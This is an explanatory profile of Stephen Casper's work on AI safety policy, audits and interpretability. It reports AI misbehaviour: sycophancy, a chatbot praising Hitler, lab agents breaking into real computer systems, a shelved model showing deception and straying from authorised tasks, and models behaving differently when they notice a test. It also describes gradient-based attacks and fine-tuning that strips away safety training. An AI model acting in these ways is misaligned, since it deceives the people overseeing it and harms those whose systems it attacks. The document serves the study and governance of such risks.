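# Stephen Casper's public writing and policy advocacy on AI safety

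## Who is Stephen Casper, and why does he put institutions before alignment?

Stephen Casper is a computer scientist and an assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. He studies how to make AI systems hard to misuse, and he writes about how governments should oversee the companies that build them. Much AI safety research aims to make systems reliably do what their makers intend, a goal Casper thinks gets too much attention. In his view, most of the danger comes from the people and companies that control powerful AI, and from the weakness of the institutions that should check them.

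### Career

Casper came to AI safety through *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more capable than humans might pursue goals nobody intended. He told Liron Shapira in a June 2026 interview on *Doom Debates* that he read it in 2018 and dropped his other plans. After time at Harvard's Kreiman Lab and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, he began a doctorate at MIT, where Dylan Hadfield-Menell supervised him in the Algorithmic Alignment Group. A Future of Life Institute profile from his student years lists interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network, first among his research interests. In his second year he told Effective Thesis, an organisation that coaches students on research topics, that he wrote code every day and mainly did technical safety research.

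He dates his change of mind to 2022 and 2023, when he came to think that the field lacked good governance more than it lacked near-foolproof tools. His publications, as listed by the Algorithmic Alignment Group, shifted the same way, but later. His 2022 papers concern interpretability and attacks on neural networks, a 2024 paper covers what auditors need to see, and papers from 2025 address AI policy and the risks of openly released models. During his doctorate he held a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models; he was there in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025). He finished the PhD in 2026 and moved to Harvard, where he and Anka Reuel lead a laboratory that studies which governance measures work and why, according to the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research*. On his Harvard Kennedy School profile, he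 declares that he has never worked for big tech and never will.

Casper still does engineering. His thesis dealt with tampering attacks, in which a tester alters a model's internals to find out what harm it could do, and he told Shapira that governance is only about half of his work.

### Some basic terms

An AI model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and modify the model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through a service that can monitor and restrict what they do.

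A safeguard is a measure that makes a model less likely to cause harm, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or monitoring how people use it. Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards withstand attempts to remove them by modifying the model. It matters most for open-weight models, because people can modify them unsupervised.

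In a third-party audit, an outside body assesses an AI system or its developer. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect and modify the model's internal parameters and computations. "Evidence-based AI policy" is the position that AI regulation should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper objects to how people use the phrase, not to evidence itself.

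Technical alignment means getting an AI system to act on the goals and intentions of the people who build or operate it. Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly. On his MIT home page, Dylan Hadfield-Menell includes the values of society as a whole and counts the design of oversight structures as part of his group's research. Casper's criticism concerns the narrow sense, and some of his disagreement with alignment researchers is about what the word means.

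### The argument of 2025

Casper set out his case in March 2025 in a post called *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He begins with a question that people in AI safety constantly ask each other: "What are your timelines?" The question implies that there will be a critical moment when humanity will either secure its future or lose it. Casper doubts such a moment is coming. He points out that forecasts about AI have a poor record and that older research agendas dealt with problems that look little like today's.

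Casper then argues that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either a single coalition will hold a global monopoly on the technology or it will spread. He thinks a monopoly is unlikely because global power structures resist overthrow, and no country took control of the world in the 1940s, when nuclear weapons might have allowed it. Transformative technologies have historically spread, and AI shows every sign of doing the same.

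Casper argues that AI could cause a catastrophe through systemic effects, which arise from many interacting causes, or through the choices of identifiable people. The harm from those choices ranges from pure accident to deliberate attack. Technical alignment helps when a well-meaning operator would otherwise lose control of a system. He concludes that it is enough for safety only if systemic effects cause no catastrophe and the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He considers both conditions highly uncertain. He thinks that once the technology spreads, some leading developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

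Casper's main comparison is with nuclear technology. Reactors produce power and bombs destroy cities when the people who control them want that, so engineers have virtually solved what he calls the "nuclear alignment" problem. Yet the world is still in danger of nuclear war, for institutional reasons. Based on the history of wars and engineering disasters, he also thinks the people who trigger an AI catastrophe are very unlikely to have been following the best safety practices of their time.

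The comparison with nuclear weapons shows that a technology can obey its users and still be extremely dangerous, but it is a weaker guide to priorities. A warhead has no goals, and one commenter complained that Casper had overlooked the danger alignment research was meant to address, an AI with goals of its own. Nuclear weapons also fit badly with the choice he presents between monopoly and spread, since only nine states have them after eighty years. Casper could fairly credit institutions with keeping the number low, but a technology can evidently stay in few hands without anyone ruling the world. In that case, a reckless owner of the most advanced systems is a serious risk rather than a near certainty.

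The post explains why alignment became so popular. The AI safety community was full of technical people, who looked for technical problems. Companies had their own reasons to like the idea, since building and aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans, could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic governments. Those incentives are a reason to be suspicious of company rhetoric, but they don't settle whether the research works.

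Casper's own priorities are governmental capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters. He calls the work a "neverending, unsexy struggle".

### Replies on the forum

The post drew a sharp discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers debate. Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, asked whom Casper thought he was arguing against. Byrnes knew of almost no alignment researchers who believed that solving the technical problem would be enough, and he named organisations that had moved into governance or divided their efforts. Casper answered that he cared less about what people said than about what they did, and that large parts of the community acted as though alignment were enough. Byrnes thought this was circular, because a community defined as the people doing alignment research will necessarily do alignment research.

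The larger dispute was over whether alignment is necessary. Byrnes compared it with biosafety. Some laboratories study potential pandemic viruses under inadequate precautions, but he did not think this made inventing BSL-4, the strictest containment level, a waste of time. He thought some people should develop the containment technology and make it cheap and easy to use, while others press laboratories to adopt it and argue against the riskiest research. Casper agreed that BSL-4 was good and said he had never claimed that alignment solutions should not exist. But he complained that the leading companies and their allies gave alignment more attention than its usefulness deserved, and that progress on it also speeds up AI development and makes misuse more dangerous.

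Casper also said in that exchange that he thought it more likely than not that the field was already good enough at alignment. This claim matters more to his argument than anything in the post, because putting institutions first follows easily if it is true. If it is false, his arguments about systemic effects and bad actors still stand, but alignment remains a problem alongside them. Byrnes told him he should have written two posts, one saying that alignment is easy and one saying that governance is off track. Byrnes would have agreed with the second. The advice was fair, because a reader can accept everything in the nuclear comparison and still expect future systems to be much harder to align than present ones.

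Another commenter objected to the word "neverending", arguing that systems vastly more competent than people would change the institutions around them and that being smarter solves many coordination problems. The commenter expected humanity to face a critical period of a few decades at most, and present institutional troubles not to outlast it. Casper replied that the disagreement depended on whether human institutions would lose control to some small regime, which he thought unlikely. The commenter answered that the objection did not assume such a takeover. Casper apologised for seeming to suggest that the commenter would welcome one, but did not answer the point about coordination.

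Casper's interview with Shapira partly explains why he puts institutions before alignment. He expects AI to be able to automate a great deal of work years before it does, because putting new systems to use is slow and messy. He also suspects that the ceiling on intelligence may be lower than Shapira supposes. He pictures the yearly probability of human extinction as a curve with a low peak and a long tail. His model is again nuclear weapons, since the 1960s were especially dangerous but surviving them did not end the danger. This is a forecast about how powerful AI will get and how fast societies will absorb it, and someone who expects a higher ceiling has little reason to accept it.

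### The case against alignment research

In the same interview, Casper put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 5 to 10%, which he considers easily high enough to make preventing it the top priority. He worries most about a gradual shift in which AI takes over more of the work and decisions, and power concentrates in a few companies and states.

Casper supports slowing AI development. If he had dictatorial power, he would make it ten times slower. He would also welcome an international treaty, though he considers one politically infeasible for now. Short of a treaty, he wants AI companies to face heavier requirements, higher taxes and more legal liability.

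He then went well beyond the post, saying he was fairly sure he would press a button that halted research on aligning superintelligent systems, if offered one. He named automated alignment research, which AI systems do themselves, and scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check. He exempted research that strictly removes capabilities from a model, which is the kind he does. Such research makes a system safer by making it less able, for example by ensuring it knows nothing about a dangerous subject. In 2025 he had denied saying that alignment solutions should not exist. The two statements are consistent only if the earlier one excludes systems smarter than humans, which are the systems that worry Byrnes and Shapira.

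Part of his reasoning repeats the post's claim that alignment prevents only the disasters that responsible people would otherwise cause by mistake. He added a charge of safety washing, which means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it mainly serves a company's product or reputation. He argued that alignment research suits this purpose very well because a company can build what it already wanted to build, describe the effort to control it as safety work, and avoid questions about its business model. The charge is plausible, but research can improve safety even when a company profits from it.

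Casper called the Jevons paradox the worst thing about alignment. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use, because people used engines more when they were cheaper to run. Casper thinks safety can work the same way. If alignment research lowers the risk of deploying a powerful system, or merely seems to, companies will deploy more such systems and more powerful ones, and total risk may go up.

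For the argument to hold, deployments must increase enough to outweigh the lower risk of each one. If alignment research halves the risk per deployment, the expected number of catastrophes rises only if deployments more than double. As an invented example, a thousand deployments that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe give an expected 0.1 catastrophes. Halving the risk to 1 in 20,000 lowers that number to 0.05 if deployments stay the same. It returns to 0.1 with two thousand deployments and reaches 0.15 with three thousand.

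That threshold applies if alignment halves every kind of risk, but Casper believes it reduces only a small part of the risk. He guessed in the interview that for each catastrophe caused by a responsible developer's unforeseeable mistake, there would be 10 or 100 caused by people who ignored best practice or meant harm. Suppose the ratio is 10 to 1, and alignment halves only the risk from responsible developers' mistakes. The risk per deployment then drops from 11 units to 10.5, and about 5% more deployments would cancel the benefit. These assumptions favor Casper's argument, because careless developers might also adopt alignment methods once they became cheap and easy to use, as Byrnes hoped for containment technology. The benefit would then be much larger. However, companies might respond to better alignment by deploying systems that can each do more damage, which would strengthen his argument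 but doesn't show up in a simple count of deployments.

Casper doesn't measure how strongly deployment responds. He told Shapira that he struggled to see how the world was not in such a regime and that it seemed entirely plausible that it was. His closest thing to evidence is a remark in the 2025 post that alignment algorithms are among the community's investments that have turned out to be of doubtful benefit to safety. That may be right, but a call to halt a whole line of research needs an estimate of how strongly deployment responds, and the remark doesn't provide one.

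Shapira thought they disagreed about how forgiving the world is. He expects no second attempt with a superintelligent system, whereas Casper expects more room for error. Casper added that even a sudden takeover would come from somebody who had neglected the available tools, either an unknown actor with an open-weight model or Elon Musk. He did not resolve the problem that if companies press on while alignment research stops, people will have less control over the systems he wants to delay when they arrive. His proposal is safest if the slowdown succeeds, but he says a treaty is not yet politically possible.

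### Were the failures foreseeable?

Casper draws much of his confidence from incidents of 2025 and early 2026. In April 2025 OpenAI's model GPT-4o became sycophantic, by his account sometimes to the point of coaching suicide. The same year Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler. Around the turn of 2026, users had Grok undress people in photographs without those people's consent. Casper told Shapira that by the end of 2023 researchers already knew enough to prevent the first two failures. They knew that models tend towards flattery, that a little extra training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and that models generalise in odd ways unless someone tests them thoroughly. The undressing was not a machine-learning problem, since xAI could have withheld the function.

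The undressing case fits his thesis well. Grok did what its users wanted and its operator permitted, so better technical alignment would have changed nothing. GPT-4o and the praise of Hitler fit less well, because in both cases a model behaved in a way its developer presumably did not want. That makes them alignment failures, even if a known remedy existed. They support the view that companies fail to apply what researchers know, but they give no reason to think that researchers know enough about more capable systems. Casper also picked the cases afterwards, and it is much easier to understand sycophancy in general than to predict which release will be sycophantic. He did not base his ratio of 10 or 100 to one on a count of incidents.

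"Best practice" is also a loose standard, because after almost any accident an investigator can find a precaution that somebody skipped. Casper has since tried to be more exact. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), which he co-wrote, makes nine falsifiable predictions about attacks that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. He told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that such an attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. That leaves out only well-safeguarded closed models, so the prediction is testable but not very bold. Terrorism is also intentional by definition, so even a correct prediction would be little evidence about accidents.

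The events of 2026 are a harder test of Casper's claim that the field is already good enough at alignment. Pazzanese reports that agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went rogue and broke into hundreds of computer systems belonging to businesses and government bodies in Australia and the United States. These breaches are not the takeover that Casper and Shapira were discussing, and Casper can say that people had warned of such behaviour for years. But they count against his claim, because these companies had more money and expertise for alignment than almost anyone.

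OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra offers evidence both for and against Casper's choice to put institutions before alignment. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The case supports Casper's view in that existing tests found the fault before release, and the public was protected by a management decision that no law had guaranteed. It counts against his view that a leading developer tried to make its newest model behave and failed by its own standard.

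The episode also supports Casper's Jevons argument, because poor alignment kept a model off the market and better alignment would have put it there sooner. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The agents that broke into other people's systems are evidence against the argument. Their developers had put them to work although they were not reliably under control, and a shortage of alignment research will not hold back a company that deploys regardless.

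## Why does he distrust companies' own safety claims, and what should outside auditors see?

Casper's case for strong institutions assumes that AI companies shouldn't be left to judge themselves. He argued this in an early 2024 LessWrong post that compared the largest AI companies to misaligned superintelligent systems. Researchers worry that such a system would pursue slightly wrong goals, gather power, mislead its testers and resist correction. Casper saw a version of each fault in the companies, which court investors, lobby governments and choose what to publish. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, pressure from employees and investors brought him back and remade the board. Casper called this incorrigibility, the field's word for a system that won't let people correct it or switch it off.

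The comparison relies on Goodhart's law, which holds that when someone pursues a stand-in for a goal hard enough, it stops being a good measure of that goal. For example, if a chatbot company trains its model on users' approval, approval is a fair guide to usefulness only until the model learns that flattery earns approval too. Casper thinks profit diverges from human welfare in the same way, and that the gap becomes dangerous when a company devotes enormous amounts of money, talent and computing power to pursuing profit.

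A Google DeepMind employee replied by rewriting one of Casper's paragraphs to be about AI safety researchers instead of companies. Researchers also need to earn money and attract partners, so the same criticism seemed to apply to them. Casper agreed that his points applied to individuals, but said that subtle misalignment does much less damage when the misaligned party has little power. Another commenter pointed out that some individuals, such as Altman, are quite powerful.

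His reply answers the objection but makes the argument less specific to AI. By this reasoning, any powerful organisation with imperfect incentives is dangerous, including the governments Casper wants to strengthen. The comparison better supports the modest conclusion that a company's assurances about its own safety are weak evidence, because it has reason to give them whether or not they are true. Most of his examples came from OpenAI, and he wrote that Anthropic seemed to take safety much more seriously than other companies. A few months later, though, Anthropic's research made him suspect safety washing.

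### A test case: Anthropic's interpretability research

Casper had worked on interpretability himself and thought the field produced too little that engineers could use. He argued this in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of forum posts he began in February 2023. By May 2024 Anthropic was about to publish a large study of sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding recognisable concepts inside a model.

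A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and each number usually helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, then uses them to approximately rebuild the original list. Its training penalises both rebuilding errors and the use of many entries. The entries, called features, often match recognisable concepts. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for its model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, although about 65% of them were effectively dead, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*. When researchers raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature far above its usual level, Claude produced text in which it claimed to be the bridge. Raising another feature made it write scam emails.

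Casper made ten predictions about the study before it came out. The prediction market site Manifold lists them in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

| What the study would do | Casper's probability | Did it happen, in his judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge by eye whether features make sense | 99% | Yes |
| Change behaviour by turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
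| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Beat standard methods of cheap retraining | 20% | No |
| Strip out abilities that the autoencoder's training data did not cover | 20% | No |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the training data did cover, as well as rival methods could | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a flaw that the training data did not cover | 5% | No |
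| Detect unusual failures without prior examples | 15% | No |
| Train the model to withstand interference with its features | 10% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits that nobody had picked to suit the method | 5% | No |

The study did exactly the three things he had given more than a 50% chance, but he wrote in *EIS XIII* (2024), the next instalment of his series, that it had fallen short of his expectations. He gave it 1 − *p* points for each thing it did, where *p* was his probability, and subtracted *p* for each thing it did not do. Its score was therefore 3, the number of successes, minus 3.74, the sum of his probabilities, which is −0.74.

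The score is poor evidence that the study was disappointing. If the ten items are treated as independent, his own forecasts made this exact result the most likely one, and they implied about a one-in-three chance that the study would do none of the last seven things. His better argument is that the three successes were not worth much, because the examples were hand-picked and Anthropic had hardly compared its method with baselines, the simpler techniques that engineers already use to change a model. In reply to a commenter, he described a fairer test in which researchers would fix a list of edits beforehand, try to make them with the autoencoder, and see whether other methods did better. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard to design because an autoencoder takes so much computation at the start.

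Casper also thought that Anthropic's publicity was misleading officials. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the British Parliament, and President Biden in a letter, that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can see the reasoning inside an AI model. The claim was false, and the programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, later admitted it.

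Several commenters blamed the investment firm rather than Anthropic. Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability work, had told the New York Times that many challenges remained, and the study's list of limitations was frank. Casper accepted most of this, but he thought that sweeping statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had contributed to the misconception. Another commenter defended the research, saying that outsiders could run Casper's comparisons but could not test the method on a model as large as Anthropic's. Casper had offered no evidence that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone, and he presented safety washing only as a growing suspicion.

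He had a stronger case about usefulness. Manifold users bet on whether anyone would achieve at least eight of the ten things by late May 2025. The question's creator presumed the answer was "no" and resolved it that way after waiting briefly for objections. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team later announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and turned to problems where it could measure progress. Neel Nanda, a member of that team, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that much simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. Casper had asked for this comparison, and the results mostly, but not entirely, supported his argument.

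His own view of interpretability became more favourable. In October 2024 he made eight new predictions about the next big study, and a Google DeepMind researcher objected that a team with one good result would publish it without waiting for seven more. Casper promised not to complain too much about a study that did one thing really well. In March 2025 Anthropic reported a more demanding exercise in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Casper titled his 2025 instalment, EIS XV, "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability". He told a commenter there that he was assuming identifying the problem was 80% of the challenge, since more training could probably correct it.

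Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards the standard Casper set in 2023. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had long aimed to fully understand neural networks and now favoured work likely to help safety within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Lindsey gave newer reasons for the change, including that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and that Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems, and did not present it as a concession to critics. Working monitors are evidence against the idea that the research was mainly for show, but outsiders know about them chiefly from Anthropic's own descriptions.

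### Levels of access

An outside audit is the obvious remedy, but its value depends on what the auditor can examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out what different kinds of access allow. Casper and Carson Ezell were equal lead authors, and they and their colleagues presented the paper at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

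| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Run standard tests, and try attacks written by hand, found by trial and error or borrowed from other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Use that information to guide attacks |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the model without copying its weights | Use the internals to design attacks, interpret the model and train it further |
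| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | All of the above, and copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, deployment details and the company's own test results | Check how the company built and tested the system, and aim new tests at the gaps |

Nobody can try every possible input, so a black-box auditor can prove that failures exist but not that there are none. The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter around it. If the company knows the test questions, it can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

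White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. The auditor can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output, then keep making the changes that make a harmful answer more likely. Text requires some approximation because words do not vary smoothly, as the colours in an image do. The resulting attacks often look like gibberish, so a person experimenting in plain English is very unlikely to find them. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on open-weight models, then reused them on the closed ones. This shows how useful internal access is, but also that a black-box auditor can get some of its benefits.

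Fine-tuning (further training) reveals abilities that a model has but normally refuses to use. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor who can only ask the model questions may therefore mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. The difference matters if someone steals the weights or if the company lets customers fine-tune the model.

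Casper and his coauthors use sycophancy as an example of what interpretability could add to an audit. If an auditor wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics, black-box tests can only provide examples. With access to the model's internals, the auditor could train a simple classifier to guess from its activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier could tell, the model would be very unlikely to be pandering. The logic is sound, but a capable model will almost certainly register a political view that a user has just stated, so auditors will seldom be able to rule out pandering this way. Casper and his coauthors acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

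Auditors can find a different kind of fault in a company's documents and data. Researchers who inspected training datasets found child-abuse material that earlier users of the data had overlooked. Internal test results show whether a company knew about a danger and how it responded. This kind of access fits Casper's wider argument best, because he expects catastrophes to come mostly from people who neglect known precautions, and a model's weights do not record what its developers knew.

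### Leaks and trade secrets

Companies could object that any auditor with deep access might leak the model or its secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest three protections. Auditors could work remotely through an interface that runs analyses on the company's servers without releasing the weights, perhaps after developing their tests on a mock version of the model. Those who need full access could work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. The law could also bind auditors to secrecy and forbid conflicts of interest, as it does for financial auditors in the United States. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

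The answer is good but incomplete. Remote access is still an open research problem, because some combinations of harmless-looking outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. The authors therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They also doubt that companies could enforce security rules on visiting auditors as firmly as on employees without legal backing. Financial auditing already has such laws, but AI auditing had no widely adopted norms in 2024.

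*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access, which it treats as the minimum needed for an informative audit, partly because it carries fewer risks than deeper access and partly because AI systems are easy to query repeatedly. This is compatible with Casper's position, since the necessary minimum may not be enough. The paper also claims that black-box results faithfully show how a system would behave in practice, which is now harder to defend. Anthropic has found models that recognise a test without mentioning it, and a model may behave differently once it notices the test.

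Experiments since then have given mixed support for deeper access. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text were better than agents without it at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. But in a larger trial, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, agents did best with tools that only queried the model. Interpretability tools helped with the easiest models to audit, but the tools that helped there often made results worse on harder models. Deep access lets auditors use more methods, but many of those methods still need work.

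### From voluntary tests to legal audits

In 2024 Anthropic published a proposal for third-party testing of AI models. Casper, again posting as scasper, praised its openness and asked why it did not discuss how much access testers should get. He would have liked Anthropic to promise auditors its documentation and data, or to work on secure ways of giving them grey-box and white-box access. His question was fair, because a company can advertise outside testing whether it gives testers only a chat window or opens its records to them.

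Until then, the publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had been mostly black-box. Companies now report much more about what happens inside their models. Lindsey describes investigations into why Claude misbehaved in several security incidents, and Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 covers how well the model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. These methods are a real improvement, but in Lindsey's examples Anthropic is investigating its own model, so the work does not replace an independent audit.

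Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). In an annual audit, an auditor could spend a week sending prompts to a model, or months examining its weights, training data and internal test results. Casper and his co-authors argued that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods, so the first Illinois reports will be hard to judge unless they describe both.

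### Gathering information independently

Outsiders can also learn a good deal from what companies choose to publish. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) built the first public database of AI agents in use, *The AI Agent Index*, and found that developers published plenty about their agents' abilities but little about their safety practices. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined fewer agents in more depth in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, on which Casper was one of two senior authors.

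The team started with 95 candidate agents and kept 30. Each had to carry out most of a task by itself, act on a computer rather than just talk, and be available to the public. It also had to attract wide interest or come from a major company. They then looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, using public sources and letters to the companies, and a second person reviewed every entry. They gave companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

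Of the 1,350 entries, 227 (17%) had no public information. Of the 240 entries about safety, 135 (56%) had none. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than its underlying model. The index is strong evidence that companies disclose less about safety than about other things, but much weaker evidence about how safe the agents are, because a company may run tests it never publishes. Staufer and colleagues also left out safety information that concerned only the underlying model, and nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

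The AI Observatory, which appeared in August 2026, collects evidence about how people use AI. Casper's clearest connection to the project is Anka Reuel, who co-leads it and runs the Harvard laboratory with him. AI companies publish reports on their users' conversations, but Reuel told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Her team combined seven existing datasets of conversations that people had agreed to share. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) gives the total as 85,633 exchanges from 24,521 conversations, involving about 5,000 people and 52 AI model versions between 2023 and 2025. The researchers labelled them by 145 features, including topic, style and sensitive uses.

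They also applied the selection method from Anthropic's research on AI at work to their own collection, and found that it would have removed 48% of the conversations. There is good reason for a study of work to leave out other chats, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic hides half of what its users do, but such a study poorly represents AI use as a whole. The Observatory's data also have flaws, because people who share their conversations may differ from those who don't, and the data end in 2025.

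Researchers can get a much larger random sample if they accept the company's help. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) covers 249,834 conversations from Claude's consumer service. Its researchers designed the categories, but Anthropic ran the analysis with its own privacy-preserving tool, which summarises and groups conversations. Before sharing the data, Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies. These were fewer than 5% of the total, but they are the ones an auditor studying misuse would most want to see.

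## Does he think lawmakers should wait for more evidence, and how has he tried to influence them?

Casper thinks weak evidence of danger from AI is a reason to pass laws that would produce more evidence, though he accepts that weak evidence can justify delaying bans and restrictions. Opponents of new AI laws often argue that nobody has produced enough evidence of danger, but much of what outsiders want to know about AI companies will stay private unless the law makes companies disclose it.

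### "Evidence-based AI policy"

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to politicians, investors and researchers who wanted stronger evidence of harm before lawmakers committed to new rules. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted lawmakers to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of computer systems already in use. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen other researchers wrote that any "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses.

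Casper and his co-authors object when people use such arguments to postpone transparency rules until someone proves the harms that transparency might reveal. They also thought the plan from Bommasani's group was too vague to act on. Its first milestone was a classification of AI risks, although other researchers had already published a large one.

### Gaps in the evidence

Casper and his co-authors argue that the available evidence systematically understates some dangers, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong.

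Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A tester can quickly see whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group, and a developer can train it to stop. The chatbot may still describe ethnic groups in subtly different ways that only careful study reveals. Lawmakers who act only on what researchers have measured will tend to neglect this subtler bias.

There is no record of an unprecedented harm before it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 on its tenth launch. Engineers had disregarded warnings about that launch partly because the previous nine missions had succeeded.

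Researchers are another source of bias. Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers and found that their authors valued technical performance far more often than users' rights or ethical principles. In *Smokescreen*, an essay that made much the same argument for general readers, Hiscott (2025) added that only 2% of those papers mentioned any possible harm. Hiscott also cited a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of those who worked on ethics, had at some time worked for big technology companies or taken money from them.

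Five of the seventeen members of Bommasani's group, for example, had company ties that their article did not disclose, and one was a vice-president at Meta. Casper and colleagues were right to criticise this, but a proposal is not wrong just because of where its author works.

Some of the distortions probably make the risks look greater than they are. Safety researchers can win attention with alarming results, and Hiscott acknowledges that some company leaders emphasise the dangers of their own products, perhaps so that regulators will see them as the only people able to manage them. Gaps in the evidence give lawmakers a reason to be less certain, but they don't by themselves show that the risks are greater than they look.

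### Tobacco, ozone and saccharin

The paper compares some calls for more evidence with the campaigns that delayed action on smoking, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, industries promoted research that cast doubt on the harm, then pointed to the doubt as a reason to wait. Casper and his co-authors include a quiz with three statements whose identifying words have been removed: one from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticised SB 1047. The statements are hard to tell apart, but the resemblance is a weak argument about AI because people ask for more evidence both when they are right and when they are wrong.

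A bigger problem is that Casper and his coauthors took their precedents from cases in which the harm proved real, but some alarms turn out to be false. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it had caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress held off the ban and required a warning label while research continued. Scientists later concluded that the cancer arose through a process that does not occur in humans, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. People who wanted more evidence before a ban were right. The case also fits Casper's argument fairly well, because the label was cheap to introduce and easy to withdraw.

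Smoking is an odd precedent for acting under uncertainty, because by 1965 scientists already had strong evidence that cigarettes caused cancer, and the industry was denying it. For many feared AI harms, the evidence does not yet exist. The ozone layer is a closer precedent. According to the paper's conclusion, scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

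### Rules that produce information

Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what AI developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Uncertainty can justify delaying a substantive rule because the rule may forbid something harmless. A mistaken process rule usually does much less damage, and in the meantime it produces information that lawmakers lack.

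The authors use this distinction to defend rules that apply only to models above a certain training cost or amount of computing power. Neither measure closely tracks how dangerous a model is, so a threshold would be a poor way to choose which models to ban. But if it only determines which models a developer must register, a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork.

The paper's 15 goals can be grouped by what they are for.

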